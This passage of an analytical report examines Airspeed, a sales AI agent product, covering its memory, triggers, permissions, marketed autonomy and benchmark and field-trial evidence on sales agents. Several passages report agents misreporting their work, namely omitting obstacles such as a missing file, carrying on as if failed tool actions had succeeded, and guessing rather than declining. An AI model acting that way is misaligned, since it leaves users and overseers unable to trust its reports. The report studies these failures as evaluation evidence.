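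Salesforce's *What Are CRM Integrated AI Agents?* (2026) makes the same complaint about outside products. It contrasts Salesforce's built-in agents, which work on real-time data, with connected ones that end up "querying a snapshot and leaving the CRM unchanged". Airspeed does write to the CRM, so the second part of the complaint doesn't apply to it. Real-time access also helps only if the CRM record is right. Between 9 and 11 June, even an agent built into Priya's CRM would have read the wrong budget.

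### Organizational memory and long inputs

Agents also need facts that aren't specific to one deal, such as how the seller's managers define a champion or what has to happen before a deal enters negotiation. Administrators can put these in organizational memory, a text that Airspeed includes in every agent's system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request).

Organizational Memory is a text box that only administrators can edit and that never updates itself, according to Glyphic's April 2026 help page, *Product Description vs. Organizational Memory*. Despite its name, it is not the kind of "ever-evolving memory" that DN Capital expects to keep competitors out. In April it was mainly a style guide, with rules on tone and formatting, and administrators described their products in a separate field. By May, Airspeed was listing playbooks and stage definitions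 among its contents. If a company changes its definition of a stage and nobody edits the text, every agent will keep receiving the old definition.

Airspeed also has memory that changes more easily. Each user has a personal memory, which builds up automatically from their first few calls and covers preferences such as using bullet points. Glyphic can also generate a playbook from at least 30 recorded calls. Agents can read the latest version, but a person has to click a button to regenerate it.

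The May guide warns that long or detailed memory text "may not be weighted heavily by the agent" unless the prompt refers to it explicitly. A month earlier, the company had told administrators to write several paragraphs because short entries produced shallow outputs. The two pieces of advice are compatible, but following both takes more work, because administrators must write at length and everyone who builds an agent must remember to add a phrase like "using the definition of a champion in memory" to the prompt.

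Research on long inputs offers a partial explanation. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models on inputs of 32,000 and 128,000 tokens (a token is about three-quarters of an English word). Every model did worse on the longer input, by a median of 10.4 percentage points, and most made up more answers. *General Decision Models* (2026) found performance losses on much shorter inputs, between 4,000 and 16,000 tokens. The three models it tested, which included DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3, made the least use of evidence in the middle of the input.

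Newer models have the problem too. *LEAPS* (2026) tested 30 models, including GPT 5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, on inputs of up to 512,000 tokens. Longer inputs made models worse at state tracking, or following something as it changes. An agent needs this skill to get Harrow's budget right from a series of calls.

But a few paragraphs of memory are short compared with a one-hour call, which is about 12,000 tokens, so length is unlikely to be the whole problem. The closest test to this case suggests that relevance matters. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) tested length and content separately on Qwen3-4B, a small model. Doubling the system prompt by repeating it barely changed the model's score on a test of tool use (22.9 to 23.6), while adding useful instructions of about the same length raised it to 37.5. A long memory text may contain only one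 sentence that matters for a given request, and mentioning that sentence in the prompt shows the model which one it is. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* describes a similar remedy, in which the model recites the relevant evidence before trying to solve the problem.

Simply giving agents less to read could make them perform worse. In *EdgeBench* (2026), a version of Opus 4.8 that could take in a million tokens stayed about four to six points ahead of a 200,000-token version throughout 12-hour tasks. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) attributes agents' decline on long tasks to the number of dependent steps rather than the length of the input. Its agents also declined faster when they saw a compressed version of their input.

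### Checking every deal for a champion

One of Airspeed's sample prompts is a question about whether a rep has identified a champion in every deal. Suppose Priya has 12 open deals on 16 June, including Harrow's main rollout and the Canada deal she created the day before, and her manager asks this question about them.

The agent first needs a list of the open deals, which depends on the owner and stage fields in the CRM. Airspeed linked the 9 June call to the main rollout, so the Canada deal has no call of its own and therefore no tracked values. If the agent relies on tracked fields alone, it may leave that deal off the list.

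Next, the agent needs evidence about each deal. The transcripts of all 60 one-hour calls, five per deal, come to about 540,000 words, or 720,000 tokens, which is more than the longest input in *LEAPS*. The agent could instead read the champion entries that Airspeed has already extracted from the calls. These are much shorter, but they carry over any extraction errors.

A third option, searching the transcripts for the best-matching passages, suits this question badly. If the search returns 20 passages, they can't cover 60 calls, and most may come from two or three deals in which people talked a lot about internal support. The other deals would then seem to have no champion. *Aggregation Queries over Unstructured Text* (2026) explains that an ordinary question usually needs one or a few supporting facts, while a question like the manager's needs evidence for every item in the answer. *HMARS*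 (2026) collected 195 questions that needed 8.6 passages on average and were chosen because standard retrieval found at most half of the evidence. The result therefore doesn't show how often retrieval fails, but the manager's question has the same structure.

*Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) measured how much harder such questions are. With 128,000 tokens of documents, its best model scored 92.3% when the answer was in a single document and 75.5% when it had to combine several. On questions that required several documents, another model's score fell from 92.6% at 32,000 tokens to 59.6% at 200,000. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) found that several leading models did well at 128,000 tokens, but their scores collapsed as the tasks became harder.

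One remedy in the retrieval study is to split a combined question into separate lookups, which here means asking about each of the 12 deals separately and putting the answers in a table. It is unclear whether Airspeed's agents do this unprompted, but the manager can ask for one row per deal, with the best quotation and its date. Another option is to check each deal when it reaches a later stage. Airspeed's *Using Deal Stage Change Agents* includes a prompt that audits one deal's recent calls, CRM fields and qualification notes.

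For the main rollout, a good answer on 16 June would be that Marta is a possible champion, with no proof yet that she has argued for the purchase. Suppose she emailed Priya on 12 June saying she had made the case to the CFO and arranged a meeting. That email would be the best evidence in the deal, but the agent can't find it if Priya hasn't let Airspeed read her mailbox and nobody has logged the email in HubSpot.

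The Canada deal shows that an agent can miss evidence when it searches one deal at a time. Marta suggested the Canadian purchase herself, but on a call that Airspeed attached to the main rollout. An agent that reads only the records linked to the Canada deal will find no calls and report that there is no champion. Searching everything from Harrow Foods could turn up her remark, so the manager should ask the agent to include other calls with the same company. The manager should also ask it to write "no evidence found" rather than "no champion" when it finds nothing.

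## What starts an agent and how much it does alone

Priya's manager uses the simplest kind of agent to ask whether every deal has a champion. Airspeed calls this a one-time query, because the manager types a question, reads the answer and saves nothing. To run the same check before every Monday meeting, a manager can save the prompt as an on-demand agent, which runs when somebody clicks a button. A live agent starts automatically whenever a trigger event happens, such as a call ending or a deal moving to a new stage.

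A live agent needs a more careful prompt than a one-time query does. Airspeed says its software asks a few clarifying questions before it runs a one-time query, so the manager can start with a vague request. When an agent starts at eight in the morning, nobody is there to answer questions. Airspeed's *Using Scheduled Agents* (2026) therefore recommends prompts that specify a time window, clear criteria and a fixed format.

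### Building an agent

Glyphic's *Building and managing Agents* (2026) describes a form with three steps: trigger, prompt and output. Users can fill it in themselves, start from a template, or answer questions about what they want and let the software draft the settings.

The prompt is an instruction in plain English, usually with variables in it. A variable is a placeholder in double curly braces, such as "deal_id", which Airspeed replaces with a detail of the event that started the agent. Without one, an agent that starts when a deal changes stage would have no deal to apply its instructions to. The variable's name has to match exactly. If a user types "dealid", the agent receives the placeholder itself instead of the deal's ID.

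With the "generalized" output setting, the agent runs once and sends the same text to everyone on a list, by email or Slack. With the "individual" setting, it runs separately for each person, using that person's own deals and calls. In one of Glyphic's examples, an agent runs at 8am on weekdays, looks for open deals with no activity in the past 14 days, and messages each rep about their own.

For a team of 20 reps, that single agent would run 20 times a day, or about 430 times a month. In Airspeed's publicity, DN Capital reports that customers built thousands of custom agents in the first four months of 2026 and that monthly runs nearly tripled between January and April. These figures are a sign of real interest, but a customer can multiply its runs by switching one agent from generalized to individual output, even if nobody reads the results.

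Users can preview an agent on real data before saving it. Airspeed then keeps a history of the agent's runs. According to Airspeed's *Agent sharing, history, and collaboration* (2026), the history covers what ran, when, and what the agent returned. A user can open an old run, ask follow-up questions about it, or share it with a colleague, who can save it as a new agent. Airspeed doesn't list the agent's intermediate steps, such as which calls it searched, as part of the history, so anyone checking a result later will mostly depend on the evidence in the result itself. This is a good reason to follow Airspeed's advice to request quotes, dates or examples from calls.

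### The four triggers

| Trigger | What starts the agent | How to narrow it | Variables available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule | A set time, daily, on weekdays, weekly or monthly | Choose the day and hour | None |
| Deal stage change | A deal reaches a chosen stage in Salesforce or HubSpot | Require a particular previous stage | Old and new stage, deal ID, deal owner |
| Processed call | Airspeed finishes processing a call | Require a tag, such as "Discovery" or "Renewal" | Call ID and title |
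| Web trigger | New information online matches a written description | Make the description more specific | Summary, source links, date |

In April 2026, Glyphic's guide listed only two automatic triggers, the schedule and the stage change. Airspeed had added the other two by mid-July, which fits its warning in May that the agents were changing "week to week".

Scheduled agents also have an option to receive their own earlier outputs. Suppose an agent warns on Friday that Harrow's CFO has never joined a call. With the option on, the agent can report a week later that the problem is in its second week, rather than presenting it as new. The option could also cause an agent to repeat mistakes. If it wrongly called Marta a champion last Friday, it would receive that error as input this Friday.

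The call trigger comes closest to solving Liska's problem of the forgotten follow-up. Suppose Priya speaks to Marta and Tom again on 14 July. Tom asks whether the software can export invoices to Harrow's accounting system, and Priya says the feature will be ready in September. After Airspeed processes the call, an agent can draft an email covering Harrow's priorities, its open questions and the agreed next steps, as in a sample prompt from Airspeed's *Using After Call Agents* (2026). The agent won't write a draft if it runs only on calls tagged "Demo" and this one has a different tag.

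The draft goes to Priya, who still has to check it and send it to Marta. This saves her the writing, which is probably the main reason reps put off follow-ups. But a rep who goes straight into three more calls can forget to send a finished draft too.

Web triggers watch for news that never comes up on a call. A user describes the kind of event to look for, and Airspeed (2026) gives "Executive leadership changes at enterprise cybersecurity companies" as a good description and "AI news" as too broad. If Harrow announced a new CFO, the agent could connect the news to Priya's open deal and suggest her next step. It would probably miss Marta's departure, because the event has to be public enough to find online and companies seldom announce changes in their accounts departments.

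### From a won deal to a handoff note

The company's standard example of a live agent is one that briefs the customer success team when a sale closes. In Priya's case, it would work like this:

1. Harrow signs the contract on 20 July, and Priya moves the main rollout from "Negotiation" to "Closed Won" in HubSpot.
2. Airspeed picks up the change and checks that the new stage is the one the agent is waiting for. If the agent also requires a previous stage, it checks that too.
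3. Airspeed fills in the variables with the two stage names, the deal's ID and Priya's name.
4. The agent searches the deal's calls and CRM data and writes the note.
5. Airspeed posts the note in the customer success team's Slack channel and saves a copy in the agent's history.

Airspeed's sample prompt requests the customer's goals and problems, any promised features or commitments, the people involved, risks and open questions, next steps, and references to the strongest evidence from calls. A good note about Harrow would explain that late payments had led two suppliers to stop deliveries, name Marta, Tom and the CFO, and mention that the Canadian branch might want the software. Above all, it would include the export feature Priya promised for September, because Harrow will expect it and nobody on the customer success team was on the call.

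The note can be incomplete or wrong even when the agent works correctly. If Priya had made her promise on her mobile, Airspeed would have no record of it. The default write-back settings didn't change the approver field in HubSpot in June, so unless somebody has corrected it, the agent will find a department head there and the CFO in the transcripts. The prompt should tell the agent how to handle such conflicts, for example by using the most recent call and mentioning the disagreement.

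The handoff agent also depends on a rep to start it. It waits for Priya to change a field in the CRM, although The Next Web wrote that Airspeed's agents act "without waiting for a rep to notice". Airspeed's own pitch is that reps are slow to update the CRM, and if Priya changes the field a week after the signature, the note will be a week late. Reps do have more reason to record a win than most other changes, since their commission usually depends on it.

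Requiring a previous stage adds another reason an agent might not start when it should. Airspeed recommends the setting for agents that run on too many deals. But if Priya's company had required "Negotiation" and she had moved the deal directly from "Demo" to "Closed Won", the agent would not have started, and the customer success team might not have known that a note was missing.

Once the note is in Slack, people have to do the rest, such as planning the installation and telling the product team about September. A customer with its own programmers can automate one more step. Airspeed's *Using the Agent Runs API* (2026) describes an interface that lets another program collect finished outputs, for instance to copy handoff notes into the customer success team's system. The customer has to write that program, which makes the change instead of the agent.

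### Permissions and rollout

Any user can build an agent, and the agent can read whatever its owner can read. If the owner of the handoff agent can't open a private call with Harrow, the agent can't use that call, and the note may be incomplete.

If the owner has broad access, the agent could instead share too much. Suppose the head of sales owns the agent and can open a private call in which Marta describes Harrow's cash troubles. With generalized output, those details could end up in a Slack channel where people without access to the recording can read them. Airspeed's rule limits what an agent reads, but the company describes no similar check on who receives the result. Individual output avoids the problem because each person's copy draws only on data that person can already see. It doesn't suit a handoff note, though, because the customer success team may not have access to the sales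 calls.

Administrators can assign an agent template to many users and switch it on or off for each of them, according to Airspeed's *Managing Agents as an admin* (2026). Assigning an agent doesn't give users access to more data. Airspeed advises administrators to begin with one team, check that messages arrive, and decide who is responsible for the prompt, the trigger and any follow-up actions. It also advises them to experiment on a copy of a template rather than on one that people are using.

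This is sensible advice, but under it a pilot succeeds if the output is useful, and a fluent note can seem very useful even when it leaves out a promise. A stricter pilot would have the rep on each deal check the first ten or twenty notes against what they remember promising. An administrator can also keep the pilot's results in the agent's history, as Airspeed suggests for noisy agents, so that errors don't reach the whole team.

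### How autonomous the agents are

Airspeed's publicity describes agents that do much more than write notes and send alerts. Agrawal said in the release announcing the company's new name that Airspeed carries out customers' critical workflows "autonomously at extreme speed and precision". The Next Web wrote that the agents update records, flag risks, generate follow-ups and route tasks. Startup Mag described "autonomous agents that can update systems automatically".

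Some directories and partners go further. GetApp lists starting outbound campaigns (sending sales messages to people who haven't asked for them) among the actions that agents perform "without human input". RevGenius, a community for salespeople that offers its members free months of Airspeed, adds "re-routing sequences". A sequence is a planned series of emails, calls and other messages to a potential customer. The research firm Sacra gives the example of an agent that changes the sequence when it detects that a champion (someone at the customer's company who supports the purchase) has left. These descriptions are so alike that they probably all come from Airspeed's marketing, which would make them one claim rather than three.

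"Autonomous" can mean that an agent starts without a person, or that it changes something in the outside world without a person's approval. Live agents start by themselves, but there is much less evidence that they change anything. In the July guides, an agent's result goes to colleagues by email or Slack, or stays in the app. Airspeed says that whether agents can update the CRM or other connected tools can "depend on your workspace setup", but that their connections to tools such as Notion, Pylon and the analytics service PostHog are read-only.

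The *Agents* section of Airspeed's help site lists 12 articles, and none has a title about changing CRM records, emailing customers or approving an agent's actions. The table below sorts the advertised actions by how well Airspeed's documentation supports them, as of July 2026.

| Advertised action | Status | What the documentation covers |
|---|---|---|
| Flagging risks | Documented | Alerts to reps and managers on a schedule or after a stage change |
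| Drafting follow-up emails | Documented | A draft for the rep after a call |
| Updating CRM records | Documented for write-back, unclear for agents | Automatic copying of call data into CRM fields, under separate settings |
| Routing tasks | Unclear | Tasks from a call go to the rep who was on it |
| Sending emails to customers or starting campaigns | Claimed only | Emails to the company's own users |
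| Changing an outreach sequence | Claimed only | Web alerts about personnel changes, with a suggested approach |

CRM updates are the hardest to classify. A help page for executives from late May says that agents update CRM fields (Airspeed, 2026). RevOps Co-op, a community for people who run sales systems, lists a "CRM Hygiene" agent that works continuously in the background. Either could be another name for write-back, which needs no agent. So the part of Airspeed that certainly changes other systems without approval follows settings an administrator fixed in advance, while the agents mainly produce text for people to read.

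According to GetApp, Airspeed syncs data from conversations to deal stages and other fields. If it does, a customer may be able to set it up so that a call changes a deal's stage and the new stage starts an agent, without anybody opening the CRM. That would be real autonomy, but it would also make extraction errors more serious. If a model misclassified "we're keen to go ahead" as a signed contract, the customer success team could receive a handoff note about a company that hadn't bought anything. Airspeed's default settings would prevent this because they don't overwrite picklists that are already filled. An administrator would have to choose to allow it.

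The claim about sequences has partial support. A web trigger can detect that a customer has a new executive, and one of Airspeed's sample prompts then has the agent suggest "a concise outreach angle". Changing the sequence would require write access to the tool that runs it, often Outreach or Salesloft. Airspeed's documentation covers importing recordings from both, which requires only read access. Sacra describes such actions as a "newer product direction" in one place and as something agents can already do in another.

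Much of the confusion comes from verbs that could mean either drafting something or doing it. DN Capital writes that the product "re-engages stalled deals", which might mean that it emails the customer or that it gives the rep an email to send. RevGenius's list of actions that Airspeed takes "beyond alerting" begins with drafting emails.

These features may exist even though they are undocumented. Airspeed turns some functions on for one customer at a time, and Sacra reports that Airspeed's analysts set up agents for customers, so a few customers may well have agents that the public guides don't cover. Airspeed may also have added some of these features since July. But the July guides don't explain how to set up an agent that changes sequences, so a buyer who wants one should ask to see it work in a test account.

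### Approval rules in other products

Other companies have published rules about when their agents need a person's approval. Octolane, a startup that sells a CRM with built-in agents, requires it for any message to someone outside the customer's company. Each message goes into a queue with the full draft and the reason for it, such as a conversation that has been quiet for seven days. The user can approve the message, edit it first or dismiss it. Internal actions, such as creating a contact or moving a deal to a new stage, happen automatically and appear in an activity feed.

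Glean, which sells a search tool and agents for company data, instead distinguishes between reading data and writing it. Glean's *Human-in-the-loop confirmations for write actions* explains that an agent in its web app pauses before it creates or changes anything in another system, or even drafts an email. The user sees which record the agent would change and can allow or cancel the step. If one run involves several changes, the agent pauses before each. Whoever builds the agent can turn off the pause for steps that seem safe.

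Two other sales products involve a person. Adobe's *Outbound Workflows* tells users to review and approve every email in a sequence before activating it. Salesforce's *Agentforce for Sales Pipeline Management Implementation Guide* describes a permission that lets reps "edit and accept", presumably changes the agent suggests.

Octolane's and Glean's rules would catch different mistakes in Priya's deal. If an agent wrote to Marta with the old price of $50,000, Octolane's queue would show Priya the full email before it went out. Glean's agent would also pause, but Glean doesn't preview emails created through Google or Microsoft tools, so she might approve the message without seeing the price. If an agent tried to enter a wrong budget in the CRM, Glean's agent would pause, but Octolane's would probably go ahead, and the wrong figure would enter the forecast. Octolane's choice is reasonable if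 people read the activity feed, because they can easily correct a CRM field but can't take back an email. Glean's rule is safer for each change but requires many more clicks, and people who approve dozens of small changes a day will probably stop reading them.

Glean's pause applies only when somebody is using the web app. Its scheduled and background agents, the equivalent of Airspeed's live agents, can perform a small set of write actions without asking for approval. Airspeed's write-back works similarly, with an administrator's choice of settings serving as permission for every later update. For its agents' other actions, Glean can notify a user that a run is waiting for approval. Airspeed has published no approval rule for its agents, and it doesn't need one as long as they only deliver text to colleagues.

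It would need one if agents began writing to customers. With a queue like Octolane's, Priya would only have to read the drafted email to Marta and click a button, which is far less work than writing it herself. But the email wouldn't go out until she did, and on a day of back-to-back calls that could be the evening. Sending it automatically would remove the delay, but then nobody would check whether the agent had the price and the September promise right.

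## Evidence that AI agents can do sales work

How often agents get this kind of work right should largely determine whether Priya's company lets one email Marta without approval. Researchers have tested agents on invented CRM records, where a program can check the result, and companies have tried AI sales agents on real shoppers. Neither kind of test is very close to a months-long sale between businesses, so the results are better evidence about the individual steps in Airspeed's work than about whether the product wins deals.

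### Tests on invented CRM records

*CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Salesforce researchers, tested AI agents in two Salesforce accounts filled with invented records, one for a company that sells to businesses and one for a company that sells to consumers. The researchers chose 19 tasks and wrote 100 questions per task for each account. In one task, the agent had to judge from a sales call whether a lead was worth pursuing. In another, it had to find quotes with invalid combinations of products. Agents could search the records and reply, and were graded on their answers. Of the experts who tried out the business-to-business account, 67% rated it realistic or highly realistic.

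In the single-turn version of the test, the agent received the whole request at once. In the multi-turn version, another language model played a user who gave the details bit by bit, so the agent had to ask for what was missing. The table shows the results on the business account for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the nine models.

| Skill | What the agent does | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|
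| Workflow | Follows a set process and takes the action it requires | 83.0% | 54.5% |
| Database | Finds records and calculates with them | 57.6% | 38.3% |
| Policy | Checks a lead, quote or solution against company rules | 41.0% | 27.0% |
| Text | Finds facts in calls, emails and articles | 34.7% | 20.7% |
| Average | | 54.1% | 35.1% |

The paper's headline figures, 58% for single-turn tasks and 35% for multi-turn tasks, come from different accounts. The 58% is from the consumer account, where the multi-turn score was only 30%.

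Gemini often failed because it didn't ask enough questions. In nine of the 20 failed conversations the researchers read, it hadn't gathered all the information it needed. Airspeed's live agents have nobody to ask, so the single-turn scores are the better comparison for them, provided their prompts contain everything they need.

The text skill is the closest to the main work of Airspeed's agents, and it had the lowest score. The grading may partly explain this, because for some questions the researchers measured how many words an answer shared with the reference answer, which penalizes correct answers that are worded differently.

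The researchers also asked the agents for confidential information, such as another customer's order details or the seller's unpublished pricing strategy. Without special instructions, none of the nine models refused more than 3% of these requests. When told to protect confidential information, Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 24% of them in the single-turn version, but its score on ordinary customer-facing tasks fell from 38.8% to 33.1%. This matters less while Airspeed's agents write only to colleagues, but an agent that answered Marta's emails by itself would have to avoid mentioning the discount another wholesaler got.

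All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to what agents can do now. Salesforce said the scores were low because the test used generic agents without context from a company's data and metadata. That is a fair point about the test, but Salesforce has a commercial interest in making it because it sells agents built into its own CRM.

### When the rep on the call is wrong

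Newer models still have trouble with one CRMArena-Pro task that resembles Airspeed's work. The agent reads a sales call and decides whether budget, authority, need or timing (BANT) rules the lead out. *Persuaded, Not Informed* (Balakavi, 2026) examined all 100 business calls for this task. In every call, the rep said the customer's timeline was feasible, and in 76, the rep also said the order fit the budget. In 31 cases, the seller's own price list or installation policy contradicted the rep.

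Seven models from four companies read the calls, and each accepted the rep's false claim in 27 to 30 of the 31 cases. Claude Fable 5.1, one of the newest, accepted it in 29. Based on these results, if Priya tells Marta that $38,000 will cover every Harrow site when the order costs $44,000 on the price list, a Custom Insight that reads only the transcript would probably record that the deal fits the budget.

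Balakavi describes this as persuasion, but the models had only the transcript and couldn't look up the price. At most, they could have flagged the claim as unconfirmed. Balakavi's other experiments are more useful. When GPT-4o mini, a small and old model, was given the price list and the policy, its share of exactly correct answers fell from 41% to 18% because it began to report problems with leads that had none. The share rose to 85% when the model only extracted the products, quantities, budget and deadline, and ordinary code did the checking.

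Stronger models gain much less from having code do the checks. Claude Sonnet 5 got 76% right when it filled in the same fields and did the checks itself, and 80% when code did the checks. The sample is small, and Balakavi works for AmpUp, which sells software to sales teams. Still, a customer can easily apply the idea by having Airspeed extract the budget and the order, then using a formula to compare them with the price list.

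### Agents that change records

A later Salesforce test, *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026), has agents change records as well as find answers. It tested 16 systems on 555 tasks in nine areas of business, with a language model playing the customer. An agent passed a task only if it met all of the task's requirements, which could include taking the right steps in the right order, replying accurately, leaving the right values in the database and not touching protected records.

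The strict grading caught errors that a reader of the agent's messages would have missed. In one run, an agent processed a $15.50 purchase twice. It took the required steps and its reply was satisfactory, but the customer ended up with 310 loyalty points instead of 155. For the four systems the researchers examined this way, grading only the replies would have raised the scores by about 11 percentage points.

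Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored highest of the 16 systems, with 83.6%. The top eight were within three points of one another, and the two weakest scored 64.3%. These scores are much higher than those from 2025, but the tasks are different, so the gap doesn't measure how much agents have improved. OpenAI's GPT-6 models weren't included.

Only 18 of the 555 tasks were about sales. They came from an application for sales development reps, who make first contact with possible customers. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol passed all 18, which is encouraging but weak evidence, because a system that succeeds 85% of the time would pass all 18 about one time in 20. Customer support was the largest area, with 125 tasks, and the hardest, with an average score of 56%.

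In 165 tasks, the researchers specified something that the agent must not do or change. The systems respected these limits in 91% of attempts but completed the whole task in only 67%. Nemotron Super 3 respected the limits most often, at 95%, but ranked 14th overall. A weak agent can avoid forbidden actions partly because it gets less done, so a customer should measure both how often an agent respects limits and how often it completes the task.

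### Getting the same task right every time

Small error rates compound over an agent's steps. If each of ten steps succeeds 95% of the time and the errors are independent, the agent gets all ten right about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). At 99% per step, it gets all ten right about 90% of the time. To finish the whole job correctly 99% of the time, it would need to get each step right 99.9% of the time.

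Writing the handoff note for Harrow could easily take ten steps, since the agent has to find the deal, search several calls, compare them with the CRM and decide which facts are current. In practice, errors in these steps aren't independent. An agent may notice a failed search and try again, or it may start with the wrong deal and get everything after that wrong too.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Microsoft and four universities, measured consistency by running each of 507 business tasks 20 times. A program checked the database after each run. The tasks included refunds, hotel bookings, insurance claims and IT requests, but no sales work.

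Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the highest success rate on single runs, at 66.5%, and succeeded in all 20 runs on 47.5% of the tasks. Kimi-K3, an open-weight model, scored 57.4% on single runs but got only 17.6% of tasks right every time. Qwen3.8-27B was the most erratic. It solved 89% of the tasks at least once in 20 attempts, but only 11% every time.

Claude Opus 5's failures are concentrated in particular tasks. It succeeded in all 20 runs on nearly half the tasks, which would almost never happen if it had a 66.5% chance on every task and every run. This makes its results more encouraging than they first appear, because a company can look for the tasks an agent fails by running it repeatedly on old deals before switching it on. If the agent writes a correct handoff note for the same deal in all 20 runs, that is much better evidence than one good demonstration. The test is less useful for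 an agent like Qwen's, whose failures are spread over most of the tasks.

On average across the models, about 80% of failures in this study involved trouble with tools. The agent ran into an error or an unsuccessful search and didn't recover, and sometimes it carried on as if the action had worked. In another 10% of failures, the agent changed the database but left it in the wrong state.

### Guessing and leaving things out

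An agent that lacks information can do less harm if it reports the gap. Models differ greatly in how often they do this, according to tests that Artificial Analysis published in October and November 2026. The firm's "hallucination rate" measures how often a model guesses when it can't answer a question correctly. The rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, both at maximum effort. It was 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

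These rates cover only the questions a model fails to answer correctly. If a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and has a hallucination rate of 59%, it guesses wrongly on about 18 of the other 30 and declines to answer 12. Airspeed's agents can consult records, so they should need to guess less often. But records have gaps, and a model that tends to guess will fill some of them. Airspeed can switch between outside models, so it could consider hallucination rates when choosing one for extraction.

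Agents can also fail to report problems that affected their work. In two tests described in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (OpenAI, 2026), the new models failed to mention obstacles, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. When checking deals for champions, Priya's manager could similarly try prompting the agent to list any calls, emails or fields it couldn't read.

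### Experiments on real customers

Sales managers want to know whether an AI agent leads customers to buy more, which benchmarks of task accuracy don't measure. The best evidence comes from experiments that randomly choose which customers encounter the AI. If the groups are large enough, they should otherwise be alike, so any difference in sales beyond chance is an effect of the AI.

*Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) analyzes seven such experiments, which a large cross-border online retailer ran between September 2023 and June 2024. Samples ranged from tens of thousands to tens of millions of users or products. The table lists the uses with a reported figure or a clear null result.

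| Use of AI | What it replaced | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot for questions before a purchase | No live help | Sales up by as much as 16.3% |
| Rewriting search queries and product descriptions | Older search software; existing descriptions | Sales up by roughly 2–3% |
| Advertising titles | The company's usual titles | No detectable effect on sales |
| Disputing chargebacks (payments that a customer's bank reverses) | The existing process | Success rate up 15% |
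| Translating live chats | The existing process | Reported satisfaction up 5.2% |

More people bought something, but the average buyer didn't spend more. Returns didn't rise and ratings didn't fall, which is some evidence that the AI wasn't talking people into purchases they regretted. The researchers estimated that the four uses that raised sales were together worth about $5 per customer a year. One of the researchers worked for the retailer during the project, and two were consultants to it.

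The chatbot's large effect makes more sense given that customers in the comparison group had nobody to ask. The AI added much less where the company already had a working process. By the same logic, Airspeed should help most at a company whose reps hardly update the CRM and often forget follow-ups, while a disciplined sales team may gain little.

*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) tested Javo, a language model trained on 4.6 million commercial conversations. From May to September 2026, the experiment randomly offered 14.8 million visitors across 100 websites either no agent, Javo or an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5.2. On 20 of the sites, it offered some visitors human chat staff instead. Visitors offered Javo brought in 10% more revenue each than visitors offered no agent (95% confidence interval 5.1% to 14.9%), although only about 8% of them wrote to it.

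On the sites with human staff, 11.26% of visitors who chatted with Javo went on to buy, book or become a qualified lead, compared with 11.20% of those who chatted with a person. A conversation cost 6 cents with Javo and $3.40 with a person. This comparison is weaker than the one with no agent because the two chat windows looked different from the start and may have attracted different visitors.

The whole trial warrants caution because Tannenbaum runs the company that sells Javo, many of the websites came through his own network, and nobody outside the company reviewed the statistics. Strangely, the results also imply that the GPT-5.2 agent earned about 6% less per visitor than no agent, since Javo earned 10% more than no agent but 16.9% more than the GPT-5.2 agent. The GPT-5.2 agent may have put buyers off, but that would be surprising given the retailer's experience with an older chatbot,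 and a measurement problem is at least as likely.

The bigger limitation for Airspeed is the kind of sale the trial covered. Of the 100 websites, 85 were shops or travel businesses and only three were in the trial's business-to-business category, which covered freight, storage and similar logistics services. For those three, the trial measured qualified leads, which are only the start of a sale. A shopper can choose a sofa alone in one visit, whereas Harrow's purchase involved Marta, Tom, the CFO and several months of calls. The software in Harrow's case also worked for the rep rather than talking to the buyer.

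### Selling and persuading in conversation

*Sell More, Play Less* (2026) introduced SalesLLM, which tests how well models sell in conversation using 1,805 sales scenarios with a language model as the customer. Its automatic scores agreed well with human judgments (a correlation of 0.86). In Tannenbaum's results from the English scenarios, the best general-purpose model scored 6.21 out of 10, compared with 6.13 for salespeople with one to three years of experience and 6.88 for those with at least five years. Javo scored 7.01.

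The choice of simulated customer affects these scores a lot. When two models played the customer in the English scenarios, the two sets of seller scores had a correlation of only 0.24. *Sell More, Play Less* also acknowledges that the scenarios don't cover business sales in which contacts are days or weeks apart and staff coordinate through a CRM, which is the work Airspeed sells software for.

There is strong evidence that AI can persuade people. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This would be relevant if Airspeed's agents negotiated with buyers, but it has little bearing on whether they can copy the right budget into HubSpot or remember what someone promised.

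Companies that want agents to contact buyers directly may lose sales if they disclose that the agents are AI. According to Tannenbaum's summary of a 2019 study by Luo and colleagues on loan renewals, chatbots sold as well as proficient staff when customers didn't know they were talking to a machine. Telling customers before the conversation cut purchases by more than 79.7%. The effect may be much smaller today, since people are far more used to AI and Javo raised revenue even though it identified itself as AI.

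### Airspeed's customer stories

The company's evidence on sales comes from customer stories, which it published under its old name, Glyphic. The most detailed is about Ascend, whose reps spent 6 to 12 hours a week entering data into Salesforce for a version of the MEDDPICC checklist. According to *Ascend achieves 30% faster sales cycles with Glyphic*, a summary on a site that collects such stories, the software took over this work and saved more than 20% of the team's time, and the average sales cycle fell from 96 days to 67.

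The title of another story, *How Glyphic Helped Enso Connect Close 15% More Deals*, also credits the software with closing them 40% faster. Glyphic's story about FERMÀT, which makes software for personalized online shopping, draws on conversations with two of the company's managers. Before using Glyphic, FERMÀT kept customer information in spreadsheets, recordings, Slack threads and reps' memories.

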